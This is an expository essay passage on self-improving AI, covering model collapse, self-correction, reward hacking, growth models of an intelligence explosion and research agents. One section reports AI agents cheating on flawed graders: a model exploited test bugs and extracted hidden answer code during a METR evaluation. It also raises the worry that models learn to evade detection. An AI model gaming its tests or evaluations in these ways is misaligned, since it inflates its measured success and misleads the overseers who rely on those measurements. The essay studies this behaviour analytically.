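Suppose the first model estimates this average from $n$ real prices, and let $v$ be the variance of its estimate, which measures the typical size of its error. Each later model makes up $n$ new prices for the next. If every new batch replaces the old one, each generation adds a fresh error of the same size, and after $k$ generations the variance is $kv$, which grows without limit. If all the batches stay in the pile, the $k$th batch makes up only $1/k$ of it and moves the estimate only $1/k$ as far. The variance is then

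$$v\left(1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots+\frac1{k^2}\right)<\frac{\pi^2}{6}\,v\approx1.64\,v$$

The title of *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) refers to this sum. The real prices' share of the accumulated data shrinks toward zero, but the error remains bounded.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) concludes, more pessimistically, that collapse generally persists in mixed data unless the synthetic share shrinks to nothing. The effect is worse in bigger models if the synthetic data differ significantly from the real data. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as collapse. *Position* (2025), a paper on the meaning of the term, emphasises whether the error grows without limit, while *Strong Model Collapse* compares training on mixed data with training on the same amount of real data. In the ticket example, keeping the original data stops the error from growing without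 limit, but the made-up prices add no knowledge. One real batch and 99 made-up ones leave the variance at about $1.63v$, whereas 100 real batches would have cut it to $0.01v$.

To make progress, the model needs new information from outside. Zenil and colleagues describe this with a formula in which $P$ is an external source of data, $Q_s$ is the model at step $s$, and $\alpha_s$ is the share of outside data in that step:

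$$Q_{s+1}=\alpha_s P+(1-\alpha_s)\,Q_s$$

Each step multiplies the remaining difference between the model and the source by $1-\alpha_s$. If $\alpha_s=1/(s+2)$, the outside share is a half at first, then a third, then a quarter, and so on towards zero. The share of the initial error that remains after $t$ steps is

$$\frac12\cdot\frac23\cdot\frac34\cdots\frac{t}{t+1}=\frac1{t+1}$$

because everything else cancels. After 99 steps only 1% of the error is left. If the outside share shrinks faster, as $1/(s+2)^2$, the correction runs out too soon and half of the initial error remains forever. What matters is whether the shares, added up over all steps, grow without limit.

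The formula leaves out sampling error, which Zenil and colleagues deal with by letting the number of examples grow, for instance as $(s+2)^2$. The model would then train on four examples in the first step, two of them from outside, and on 10,201 in the hundredth, about 101 of them from outside. So the outside share can shrink toward zero while the amount of outside data keeps rising. The formula also takes the model only as far as $P$. If $P$ is human writing, the result is a very good imitation of human writing, and a system needs some other source of correction to go further.

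### Language models and Solomonoff's ideal predictor

Some researchers argue that language models already approximate Solomonoff induction, the ideal method that weighs every program that could have produced the data. If so, training on text might give models a general ability to find the rules behind the data they are given. Zenil and colleagues tested 26 versions of the Qwen, Gemma and Ministral models, with 0.8 billion to 35 billion weights, on sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2.

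The test uses a property of all mixtures of predictors. If a mixture gives one of its members a weight $w$, it always gives a sequence at least $w$ times the probability that this member gives it. With a weight of 10%, the mixture therefore needs at most $\log_2 10\approx3.32$ more bits than the member to encode any sequence. The member in this test was a simple counting rule that predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far.

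All 26 models did worse than this limit on their worst sequence of 24 digits. The best model trailed the counting rule by 4.5 bits, so it gave the sequence about one twenty-third of the probability that the rule did. The median model trailed by 36.5 bits, a factor of about 100 billion. Over 256 digits, the gap levelled off at 7 to 13 bits for three of the models and kept growing for three others.

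The 10% weight came from a reference mixture that the researchers built themselves. In Solomonoff's own mixture, the counting rule's weight would depend on the length of its program. If that program took 50 bits to write, the ideal predictor could itself trail by up to 50 bits, which is further than the median model did. The models that kept falling further behind are better evidence of a difference from the ideal predictor, though 256 digits may be too few to be conclusive.

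The set-up also affected the results. Zenil and colleagues counted only the probability that a model gave to the three digits, which for one model meant discarding up to 83% of the total. When they put a space after each digit, one series of models largely lost its apparent improvement with size, at least up to 9 billion weights. They don't claim that a neural network could never learn Solomonoff-like methods. They also say that recent systems such as OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable are no longer purely statistical, because they combine neural networks with explicit programs and rules. The test therefore provides little evidence about the systems for which people now make the boldest claims.

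### Correlations and causes

Zenil and colleagues also cite the computer scientist Judea Pearl's *Causality* for another limit on learning from data. Different causes can produce identical correlations. Suppose the office's clients complain about 10% of the trips booked early and 30% of those booked late. Early booking may prevent complaints by securing better trains. Or organised clients may both book early and complain less, in which case the timing makes no difference. Both explanations fit the records, and collecting more records of the same kind would not help to choose between them.

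The explanations predict different results if someone changes the timing. Pearl writes $do(\text{early})$ for booking every trip early, whatever the client is like. If timing is the cause, complaints should then fall to 10% overall. If the clients' habits are the cause, and half the trips are for organised clients, complaints should stay at 20%. The ticket agent can test this by tossing a coin to decide whether to book each trip early or late. With 100 bookings of each kind, a gap of 20 percentage points in the complaint rate would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

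This is a good reply to Pearl's point, because a self-updating agent acts as well as observes. But its actions aren't automatically experiments. If the agent books early whenever a client seems organised, its own records will reproduce the misleading correlation. The office may also object to having its tickets delayed at random for an experiment. A language model can also learn about causes from reports of experiments that other people have run. Zenil and colleagues accept that observations can sometimes identify a cause, given strong enough assumptions, and that an intervention may fail to identify one.

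### What an external check adds

Zenil and colleagues concede that their argument does not apply to a system with an external check. AlphaZero had one, because the rules of chess determined who had won. A program that rewrites code can check its work by timing the new version. Such systems can improve even when almost all their training data is synthetic, because something other than the model determines what counts as success.

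In one experiment, three learners started with the first eight digits of a sequence with a hidden rule and added more digits over 14 rounds. The first added its own predictions and ended with 53.8% accuracy on the next 64 digits. The second received the true digit at a random position each round and reached 99.0%. The third received the true digit at the position where its prediction was least certain and reached 100%, finding the rule in about five rounds on average, compared with seven for the second. All three were perfectly consistent with the digits they had accepted, so the first learner had no internal sign that anything was wrong.

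That learner had no real chance, however, because eight digits can distinguish at most 256 cases and there were 11,250 candidate rules. The experiment illustrates the data-processing inequality more than it tests what a language model can do by thinking again, since a model checking its answer often has all the information it needs.

Early evidence on such self-correction was discouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer questions, review their answers, and answer again. On 200 school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. Its accuracy rose to 97.5% when the researchers used the correct answers to stop the process as soon as GPT-4 was right, so that it couldn't replace a right answer with a wrong one. The researchers also found that the gains reported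 for Reflexion on reasoning questions depended on access to the correct answers.

Newer models do better, at least where checking is easy. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models logic puzzles that asked for true and false values satisfying a formula. A solution can be very hard to find, but is easy to check by putting in the values. When the models reviewed their answers without any feedback, they removed 66% of their errors on average. They changed a correct answer to a wrong one on at most 2.1% of puzzles.

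On harder reasoning questions, the benefit was smaller and less reliable. In one multiple-choice test, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed wrong answers to right ones on 12.75% of the questions and right answers to wrong ones on 13.25%. In a word game where players give clues, it changed its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell. Stav and colleagues didn't test whether the models would have gained as much from answering several times and taking a majority vote. Huang and colleagues had found that a majority vote among nine answers scored 88.2%, while a debate between copies of a model that used the same number of answers scored 83.0%.

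Developers can also train models to correct themselves. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reviews this research and identifies feedback on outcomes as the part of the training that produces self-correction. A model that corrects itself without help after release may therefore have learned to do so from an external check during training.

### Machine-checked mathematics

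Mathematics is the hardest case for the objection, because a computer can check a proof step by step. In October 2026, a year after the Erdős episode, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they cover 372 families of results from about 4,000 problems, with an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each. Many of the proofs come with versions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them. OpenAI says some of the others may contain errors.

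A valid proof of an open problem is knowledge that no earlier text contained. The axioms already implied the result, but mathematicians didn't know it. If even a modest share of AI-generated proofs of such problems are correct and new, statistical training combined with search and checking can produce new knowledge. The objection that a system can't go beyond its data then applies only to facts that the data leave open, such as whether a client gets seasick, and an agent can find those out by asking or measuring.

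Lean can't establish that a result is new, or that the model found it without help. It would have accepted GPT-5's solutions to the Erdős problems if someone had correctly translated the old papers into Lean. OpenAI told Scientific American that a single agent had produced nearly every paper from a single prompt. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland says in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can replicate them with the model.

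A correct proof may also teach people very little. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for flowing fluids. Mathematicians believe that the 166-page proof is correct, but the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said it was very difficult to extract any human understanding from it, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Human mathematicians had also been getting close to a solution. This makes the model's own contribution harder to judge, though it doesn't show that the model merely rearranged old proofs.

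### When cheating counts as success

A perfect proof checker can still approve a proof of the wrong statement, because it checks only the formal statement it is given. In Lean, 3 minus 5 equals 0 if the programmer has declared the numbers as natural numbers, which can't be negative. A careless translation from ordinary language into Lean can therefore turn a hard problem into an easy one. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, cites work on this "faithfulness gap" between ordinary and formal statements. Most checks are far less strict than Lean. The WebArena grader, for example, gave credit to agents that had given up.

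An agent that learns from a flawed check will learn whatever the check rewards. Suppose it succeeds on 30% of its tasks when it works honestly and passes the check on 90% when it cheats. At first it cheats on 1% of its attempts. After each round, it trains on the attempts that the check accepted and learns to cheat at the rate found in those attempts. Cheating passes three times as often as honest work, so the odds of cheating triple every round. Cheating rises from 1% of attempts to 3%, 8%, 21% and 45%, and reaches 98.5% after eight rounds. The agent's measured success rate climbs from 31% to 89%, while the share of tasks it really completes drops from 30% to less than 1%.

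Testers have the same problem when they try to measure a model's ability. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model sometimes cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or breaking the rules of a task. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness, and its estimate of the time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored the attempts that involved cheating.

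| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR also notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. METR tested a finished model, so we can't tell from its results how the model came to cheat. But a developer who trained a model on the same tasks and counted every pass as a success would reward exploits along with real solutions.

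In the example above, cheating becomes less common if the grader catches more than two-thirds of it, because honest work then passes more often than cheating does. But the agent can still learn the kinds of cheating that the grader misses. METR similarly worries that if future models show much less bad behaviour, they may have learned to avoid detection rather than improved.

The difficulty grows if the agent also revises its own grader, since it can then raise its score by making the grading easier. Zenil and colleagues regard this as the hard case for broad self-improvement. The problem doesn't arise for a chess program, because the rules of chess stay the same however well the program plays. A system meant to improve at everything would have to keep developing new tests, and some of those would need checking too.

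## When would self-improvement speed itself up into a singularity?

An agent with a perfect grader could still improve at a steady or slowing rate. Suppose the ticket agent needs ten failed bookings to learn its first lesson. If every later lesson also takes ten, it will have learned ten lessons after 100 failures. If each lesson takes 10% more failures than the one before, it will have learned only seven.

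Now suppose that the agent also gets better at learning, so that each lesson takes 10% fewer failures than the one before. The lessons take 10 failures, then 9, then 8.1, and so on. These numbers add up to 100, so in theory the agent learns an unlimited number of lessons from its first 100 failures. The arithmetic stops making sense after 22 lessons and about 90 failures, because the next lesson would then take less than one failed booking.

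### Getting better at getting better

Researchers call this third kind of progress recursive self-improvement. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, separates it from two weaker kinds of change. Software can modify itself without improving at all, as some computer viruses do to hide from antivirus programs. It can also improve at its task while keeping the same basic method, but then the gains usually shrink. In Yampolskiy's example, a program that speeds up other programs might make itself 20% faster the first time it runs on its own code and 3% faster the second, then stop improving after a few more rounds. A recursive self-improver would have to get better at improving itself, for example by inventing a faster kind of memory rather than just buying more memory.

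By this measure, ReasoningBank and most of the other memory systems in the 2026 experiments improved only at their tasks. People wrote the procedure that turned attempts into lessons, and the agents never changed it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all describe systems that improve against a fixed standard, usually with people auditing the results. Very few systems revise both themselves and the standard without human review.

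### Good's argument and what it leaves out

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for acceleration. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the argument assumes the process can repeat, with each machine building a better one.

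Repeated improvement isn't enough for an explosion, however. Suppose the first machine builds one that is 10% better, which builds one that is 5% better, with the gain halving each time. Every machine designs a better machine, just as Good said, but none is more than 22% better than the first.

The philosopher David Chalmers filled this gap in 2010 with his proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next generation. In Yampolskiy's summary, Chalmers argued by induction that if each system can build a slightly more capable one, superintelligence follows after enough generations. With a 10% gain each time, the 25th successor would be almost 11 times as capable as the original.

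The induction doesn't specify how long each generation takes. If each takes a year, capability grows by 10% a year. If the first takes a year and each later one takes twice as long as the one before, the 25th successor arrives after 33 million years. If each later one instead takes half as long as the one before, capability reaches a strict singularity after two years.

### Proving a change is better, or testing it

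Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, described in 2003, is a design for a program that could rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites. The program contains a formal description of its own code, its hardware, the known properties of its environment, and its goal. It spends part of its time searching for a proof that a particular rewrite would serve the goal better than continuing to search. It makes the rewrite only if it finds such a proof.

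This prevents the ticket agent from learning false lessons, as long as the formal description is right. But to change how it chooses trains, the agent would need axioms it could use to prove something about its clients' tempers. Many good changes have no such proof, and others have proofs too long to find. Yampolskiy groups the Gödel machine with brute-force searches that are optimal in theory but infeasible in practice.

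The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and others described in 2025, replaces the proof with a test. It starts with a single coding agent, made up of a language model and a harness. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive and has it modify its own harness in response to a task it failed. The system tests the new version on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it still works as a coding agent. Weaker versions are kept too, because a change that doesn't help at first can lead to one that does.

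After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of real software repair problems, compared with 20% for the original. Its improvements included better tools for editing files. Performance rose less in a comparison run where the original agent did all the rewriting. This suggests that some of the gain was recursive, because agents that were better at coding were also better at improving coding agents.

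But the language model's weights never changed, and the researchers chose the test problems and wrote the rules for picking which agent to modify next. The system could therefore find better ways to use that model, up to the limit of what the model could do.

### The growth equation

Most models of an intelligence explosion use some version of one equation:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=c\,A^{r}$$

Here $A$ is the system's capability, $dA/dt$ is the rate at which that capability grows, and $c$ sets the overall pace. The exponent $r$ determines how much a more capable system speeds up its own improvement. A system four times as capable improves twice as fast if $r=0.5$ and sixteen times as fast if $r=2$.

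Suppose that $A=1$ at the start and $c=1$ per year, so that capability begins by growing at the same speed whatever $r$ is.

| | After half a year | After 0.9 years | After one year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r=0.5$ | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.25 | 36 |
| $r=1$ | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.7 | About 22,000 |
| $r=2$ | 2 | 10 | Infinite | |

When $r=1$, growth is exponential. Below that, capability keeps rising but its percentage growth falls. Above it, the equation has a singularity in the strict sense, at the time

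$$T=\frac{1}{c\,(r-1)}$$

which is a special case of a bound in Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*. With $r=1.1$ the singularity comes after ten years, and with $r=1.01$ after a hundred. So whether there is a singularity depends on which side of 1 the exponent falls, but whether anyone alive would see it depends on how far above 1 it is.

Whether growth reaches a singularity also depends on the equation. Ord shows that if $dA/dt=A\log A$, $A$ grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite. If $A$ starts at 2.7, it passes 500 million after three years. Evidence of faster-than-exponential progress would therefore not be enough to show that it was heading for a singularity.

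It is also unclear what $A$ should measure. Several recent models use it for efficiency, meaning how much AI work a given set of chips can do. Ord points out that the equation then describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, but not necessarily in the intelligence of each AI system. He regards this as a lower bound, since the AI systems doing the research could also work on increasing intelligence if that were more productive.

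### What sets the exponent

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, and Ord both derive the exponent from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe innovation. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. In Ord's notation, the equation is

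$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\delta\,L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

where $L$ is the amount of research labour and $\delta$ is its productivity. The number $\lambda$ shows how much extra researchers add. If it is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, because they duplicate each other's work. The number $\beta$ shows how quickly ideas become harder to find.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so $L$ is proportional to $A$. Substituting this into the equation gives the growth equation with

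$$r=1+\lambda-\beta$$

Progress speeds itself up if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, because then the growing workforce more than makes up for ideas getting harder to find. The workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could generate about ten trillion tokens a day. If a model needs half a million tokens to do a day of expert research, that equals the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's models.

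Chan and colleagues base $\lambda$ and $\beta$ on a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of the history of three areas of AI research. The central estimates of $\lambda/\beta$ range from 1.2 to 1.9, and any ratio above 1 means acceleration. But the 90% intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21), and only the last excludes a slowdown.

On average, $\lambda$ is 1.40 and $\beta$ is 1.01, which makes $r$ 1.39. If the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today. In the equation, the singularity follows less than two months later. The tenfold speed-up is therefore uncomfortably close to the point where the model has to fail.

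The estimated $\lambda$ of 1.40 is also suspicious. It implies that doubling the researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas $\lambda$ is normally at most 1 because adding researchers leads to duplicated work. A likely reason is that computing power grew rapidly over the same years, so the analysis may credit researchers with progress that came from extra chips. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would bias the estimate upwards. If $\lambda$ were 1 and $\beta$ stayed at 1.01, $r$ would be 0.99 and there would be no explosion. This is only a rough check, since the analysis estimates $\lambda$ and $\beta$ together.

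Other problems could mean the true exponent is higher than estimated. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training. They also treat researchers as interchangeable, though one brilliant researcher may find something that a million mediocre ones would miss.

### Chips, time and the tasks that remain

The 20 million AI researchers would all need computing power for their experiments. Without more of it, their output would depend on how well research labour can substitute for computing. If every experiment needs a fixed amount of both, a thousand times as many researchers with the same chips would produce nothing extra, because the added researchers would be waiting for computing time. If research output is proportional to the square root of labour times computing, they would produce about 32 times as much. In the growth equation, this second assumption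 halves the effect of $\lambda$ and lowers $r$ from 1.39 to 0.69, which turns an explosion into a slowdown.

Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the substitution between labour and computing from changes in their prices, but Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), describe the attempt as inconclusive. Chan and colleagues say that, on the limited data available, software alone could not produce an explosion if useful experiments have to grow as the largest models grow. However, researchers can already predict some properties of large models from much smaller ones, and AI researchers might find ways to do this more often.

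Time is a separate constraint, because training a leading model can take three months or more. Ord calls the time from one generation to the next the generation time, and shows that a strict singularity is impossible unless it shrinks rapidly towards zero. With a fixed cycle of three months, only eight generations fit into two years. If each were ten times as capable as the last, the final one would be 100 million times as capable as the original model. This would certainly be a singularity in Vinge's sense, but capability would still be finite on every date. The ticket agent reached the same limit when its next lesson would have had to take less time than one failed booking.

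Developers could shorten the cycle by repeatedly improving one model after its main training, which is much quicker than training a new one. A self-updating agent can shorten it further by changing its notes after every task. But a quick cycle of small improvements doesn't help much if large improvements still require a full training run.

Tasks that AI can't do also create a bottleneck. If AI made 90% of the work in a research project instantaneous and people did the other 10% at their old speed, the project would still take a tenth of its original time. Cunningham and colleagues expect such uneven progress to cause growth spurts. If training a model involved two processes that each used half of the computing, and AI kept making only one of them more efficient, progress would look rapid at first, but total efficiency could never more than double. Some processes also have little room for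 improvement. If a piece of code already uses half of a chip's capacity, improving the code can at most double its speed.

An acceleration could be confined to a few kinds of ability, though Good's argument doesn't distinguish between them. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, AI is more likely to accelerate at tasks with quick, reliable checks, such as making training code more efficient, than at everything. The system might then improve its own algorithms faster and faster without becoming generally intelligent, because its skill at running a business or a hospital would barely change. Cunningham and colleagues also allow that a narrow system might discover how to learn efficiently in new environments, which would broaden its progress.

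### Why the curve would bend

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. Jafari and colleagues list physical limits that would prevent it, including the minimum energy needed to erase a bit and the rate at which chips can move data. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), including Legg and Hutter, say that frictions in natural, finite systems typically slow growth long before any singularity, producing an S-shaped curve.

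A simple way to model this is to add a ceiling, $K$, to the equation:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=c\,A^{r}\left(1-\frac{A}{K}\right)$$

While $A$ is far below $K$, the term in brackets is close to 1 and has little effect. As $A$ approaches $K$, the term falls to zero and growth stops.

The S-shape is reassuring only if the ceiling is low. With $r=2$, $c=1$ and a ceiling of 2, capability can at most double. With a ceiling of one million, capability takes about a year to reach half a million, and for nearly all of that year its curve is indistinguishable from one that goes to infinity. Genewein and colleagues say nobody knows when the frictions would take effect in AI research, whose automation has only just begun.

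Capability may also reach a ceiling while efficiency can still improve a lot. A program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly can't get any better at it, even if it can be made to use less compute. Some areas of human work may have similar ceilings, but others, such as mathematics, have no apparent ceiling.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. It also reports that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and no outsider has published a check of them.

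Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it measures how much of the work is automated, not how much faster research progresses. Suppose those tasks used to take 26% of the researchers' time, AI now does them instantly, and the researchers spend the saved time on the rest of their work. They would do that work about 35% faster. That would be valuable, but a single 35% speed-up doesn't make the next one larger. Progress could speed up by less if the automated tasks were less important than the rest, or if the researchers spent much of their time checking the results.

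Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the whole loop, from better algorithms to a more capable model to more research and back to better algorithms. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI built by combining many benchmarks. Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about 4.5 points. For progress to accelerate without more people or chips, that gain has to increase research effort enough to double efficiency again in less time. They calculate that this requires each point to make research at least 15% more productive.

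Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%. Claude Opus 4.8, from 2026, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. Studies of the earlier models had found no clear benefit to engineers. By the time of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, so doubling the algorithms' efficiency would increase research effort by just under half. That would add to progress, but not enough for the loop to sustain an acceleration.

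This estimate is probably too high, because people tend to overrate how much a tool helps them, and writing code faster speeds up only part of research. In a METR survey, which also relied on self-reports, technical workers put the gain at between 1.4 and 2 times. Even a twofold gain over the 16 points is about 4% per point. To reach the threshold, research would have had to become more than nine times as productive over those 16 points.

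But the 15% threshold is uncertain too. It depends on Cunningham and colleagues' assumption that algorithms improve in proportion to research effort, including computing. They base this on both having roughly tripled each year. Their figure for the return on research is therefore 1, compared with the 1.2 to 1.9 that Chan and colleagues cite for labour alone. The benefit per point also seems to be rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that its researchers find them increasingly worth running. Chan and colleagues agree that the threshold hasn't been reached but think that newer systems are probably close to it.

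Fast progress on benchmarks can't show whether self-improvement is speeding itself up. According to Chan and colleagues, the time horizons that METR measures used to double about every seven months, and have doubled about every three months since 2024. That may be partly because AI is helping to build AI, but companies also bought far more chips over the same period. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which models self-improvement much as epidemiologists model an infection, concludes that progress can be rapid without feeding on itself. It can also begin to feed on itself before anyone sees it speed up.

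Forecasts are therefore hard to interpret. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of Chan's co-authors, gave a 60% chance that AI could build its own successor by the end of 2028. In METR's 2025 study, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective computing power would triple by 2029, and experienced forecasters gave 8%. These estimates don't contradict each other, because AI could build its successor without doing so faster than people would have. In the title of a November 2026 update cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted an intelligence explosion in 2027.

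### Do research agents learn from their own research?

If self-updating agents are to drive an acceleration, one research project should make them better at the next. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*. They gave five AI agents sequences of three to five related machine-learning problems, such as forecasting traffic or finding the equation behind some data. The agents had 30 minutes per problem to write code and run experiments. As in *Continual Learning Bench*, one copy of each agent kept its experience and another started afresh on each problem. The weights of both copies were frozen.

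All five agents found good solutions sooner when they kept their experience. A quarter of the way through the allotted time, their best solutions scored an average of 24 points more, out of 100, than those of the copies that started afresh. By the deadline the gap had shrunk to 1.2 points. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended with clearly better final solutions:

| Agent | Gain in search score | Gain in final score |
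|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

The search score rewards an agent for finding good solutions early. The gains came from getting a first working solution more quickly or from starting with a better one. After Qin and colleagues controlled for both, none of the agents improved its solutions faster than the copy without experience. The agents had learned to set up a project, but they hadn't become better at the research that followed. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that did best without experience, gained nothing from it in their final scores. If the same is true of later models, experience of this kind may matter less as models improve, whereas acceleration would require it to matter more.

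The content of the lessons also mattered less than one might expect. In a separate test on energy forecasting, Qin and colleagues gave agents written lessons from either earlier problems in the same series or an unrelated series. Both kinds raised the final scores of Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 by similar amounts compared with no lessons. Zhao and colleagues had also found that irrelevant advice worked about as well as relevant advice. Specific lessons could also do harm, as when Sonnet 4.6 kept using a weaker type of forecasting model because its notes favoured that type.

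One hint of compounding came from the three artificial series, where every problem used the same underlying data. Four of the five agents gained more search speed from experience on each later problem than on the first. But five half-hour problems are too few to show whether the gains would continue to grow, and Qin and colleagues ran most of the comparisons only once. The agents also could not use the results of research to train a better researcher, as AI companies do between one model and the next.

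## Does general intelligence require self-awareness?

The research agents learned to set up a project faster but did not get better at the research that followed. Some people would say they lacked self-awareness. That term covers at least four different things, and learning from failure depends much more on some than on others.

A system has conscious experience if it feels like something to be that system. A self-model is information the system has about itself, such as a note in the ticket agent's file that the agent tends to put the month first. A system knows what it knows if it can tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong. It has access to its inner workings if it can detect the processes that produce its behaviour, instead of inferring them from the results as an outsider would.

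The ticket agent can learn one hotel's date format without any of these. When the form rejects a date, the agent notes that the site takes the day first. A self-model helps when the fault is the agent's rather than the site's. A note such as "I put the month first unless something stops me" is useful on every new site. But the agent can discover this habit from its booking records, as the office manager could, without examining its own internal processes.

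### Knowing what one knows

Suppose asking the manager to check a booking costs £2 of her time and always prevents a mistake, and a wrong booking costs £40. Asking is worthwhile if the chance of a mistake is above 5%. An agent that gets 20% of unfamiliar forms wrong but estimates its risk at 1% will never ask, so it will lose an average of £8 per booking on these forms instead of £2.

Knowing what one doesn't know can also speed up learning. In Zenil and colleagues' experiment, the learner that received the digits it was least sure of learned faster than the one that received random digits. The second learner was nearly as accurate in the end, though, so this kind of self-knowledge was helpful but not necessary.

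Language models have some self-awareness. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models were reasonably well calibrated when questions presented the options in the right format. A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives an 80% probability are right. In 2025, Ferrando and others found signals inside a model that distinguish names it recognizes from names it doesn't. Changing these signals changed how often the model made things up.

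A model may still judge by familiarity rather than by checking what it can recall. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) cites a case in which the mechanism for recognising a name worked separately from those that retrieved facts about it. The ticket agent would save the same money either way if its estimates were accurate, but a model that judges by familiarity risks mistaking an unfamiliar kind of work for a familiar one.

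### A program that prints itself

The strongest formal case for self-awareness concerns a system's access to its own workings. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) argue that a system can't keep improving itself without help unless it can simulate itself. They describe self-simulation as a computational ability that need not involve conscious experience.

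They start from a problem that John von Neumann considered in the late 1940s. Machines generally make things simpler than themselves, but living things have offspring as complex as they are and, over many generations, more complex descendants. Von Neumann concluded that there must be a critical size below which machines can build only simpler machines and above which they can build equally or more complex ones.

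Von Neumann designed a machine that could copy itself. Its three parts are a constructor that builds whatever a blueprint describes, a copier that duplicates blueprints without interpreting them, and a controller. The blueprint describes all three parts but not itself, since a blueprint that included a full picture of itself would need a picture within the picture, and so on forever. The controller has the copier duplicate the blueprint, has the constructor build a new machine from the original, and attaches the duplicate to the new machine.

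A short computer program can do the same thing with text. This one, in the language Python, prints its own code exactly:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template with a gap marked `%r`. The second line fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template and prints the result. The program uses the template twice, once as instructions for what to print and once as text to copy, just as von Neumann's machine does with its blueprint.

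Kleene's second recursion theorem, from 1938, generalises this trick. Take any mechanical procedure $f$ that turns the text of one program into the text of another and always finishes. The theorem states that there is a program $e$ for which

$$\varphi_e\simeq\varphi_{f(e)}$$

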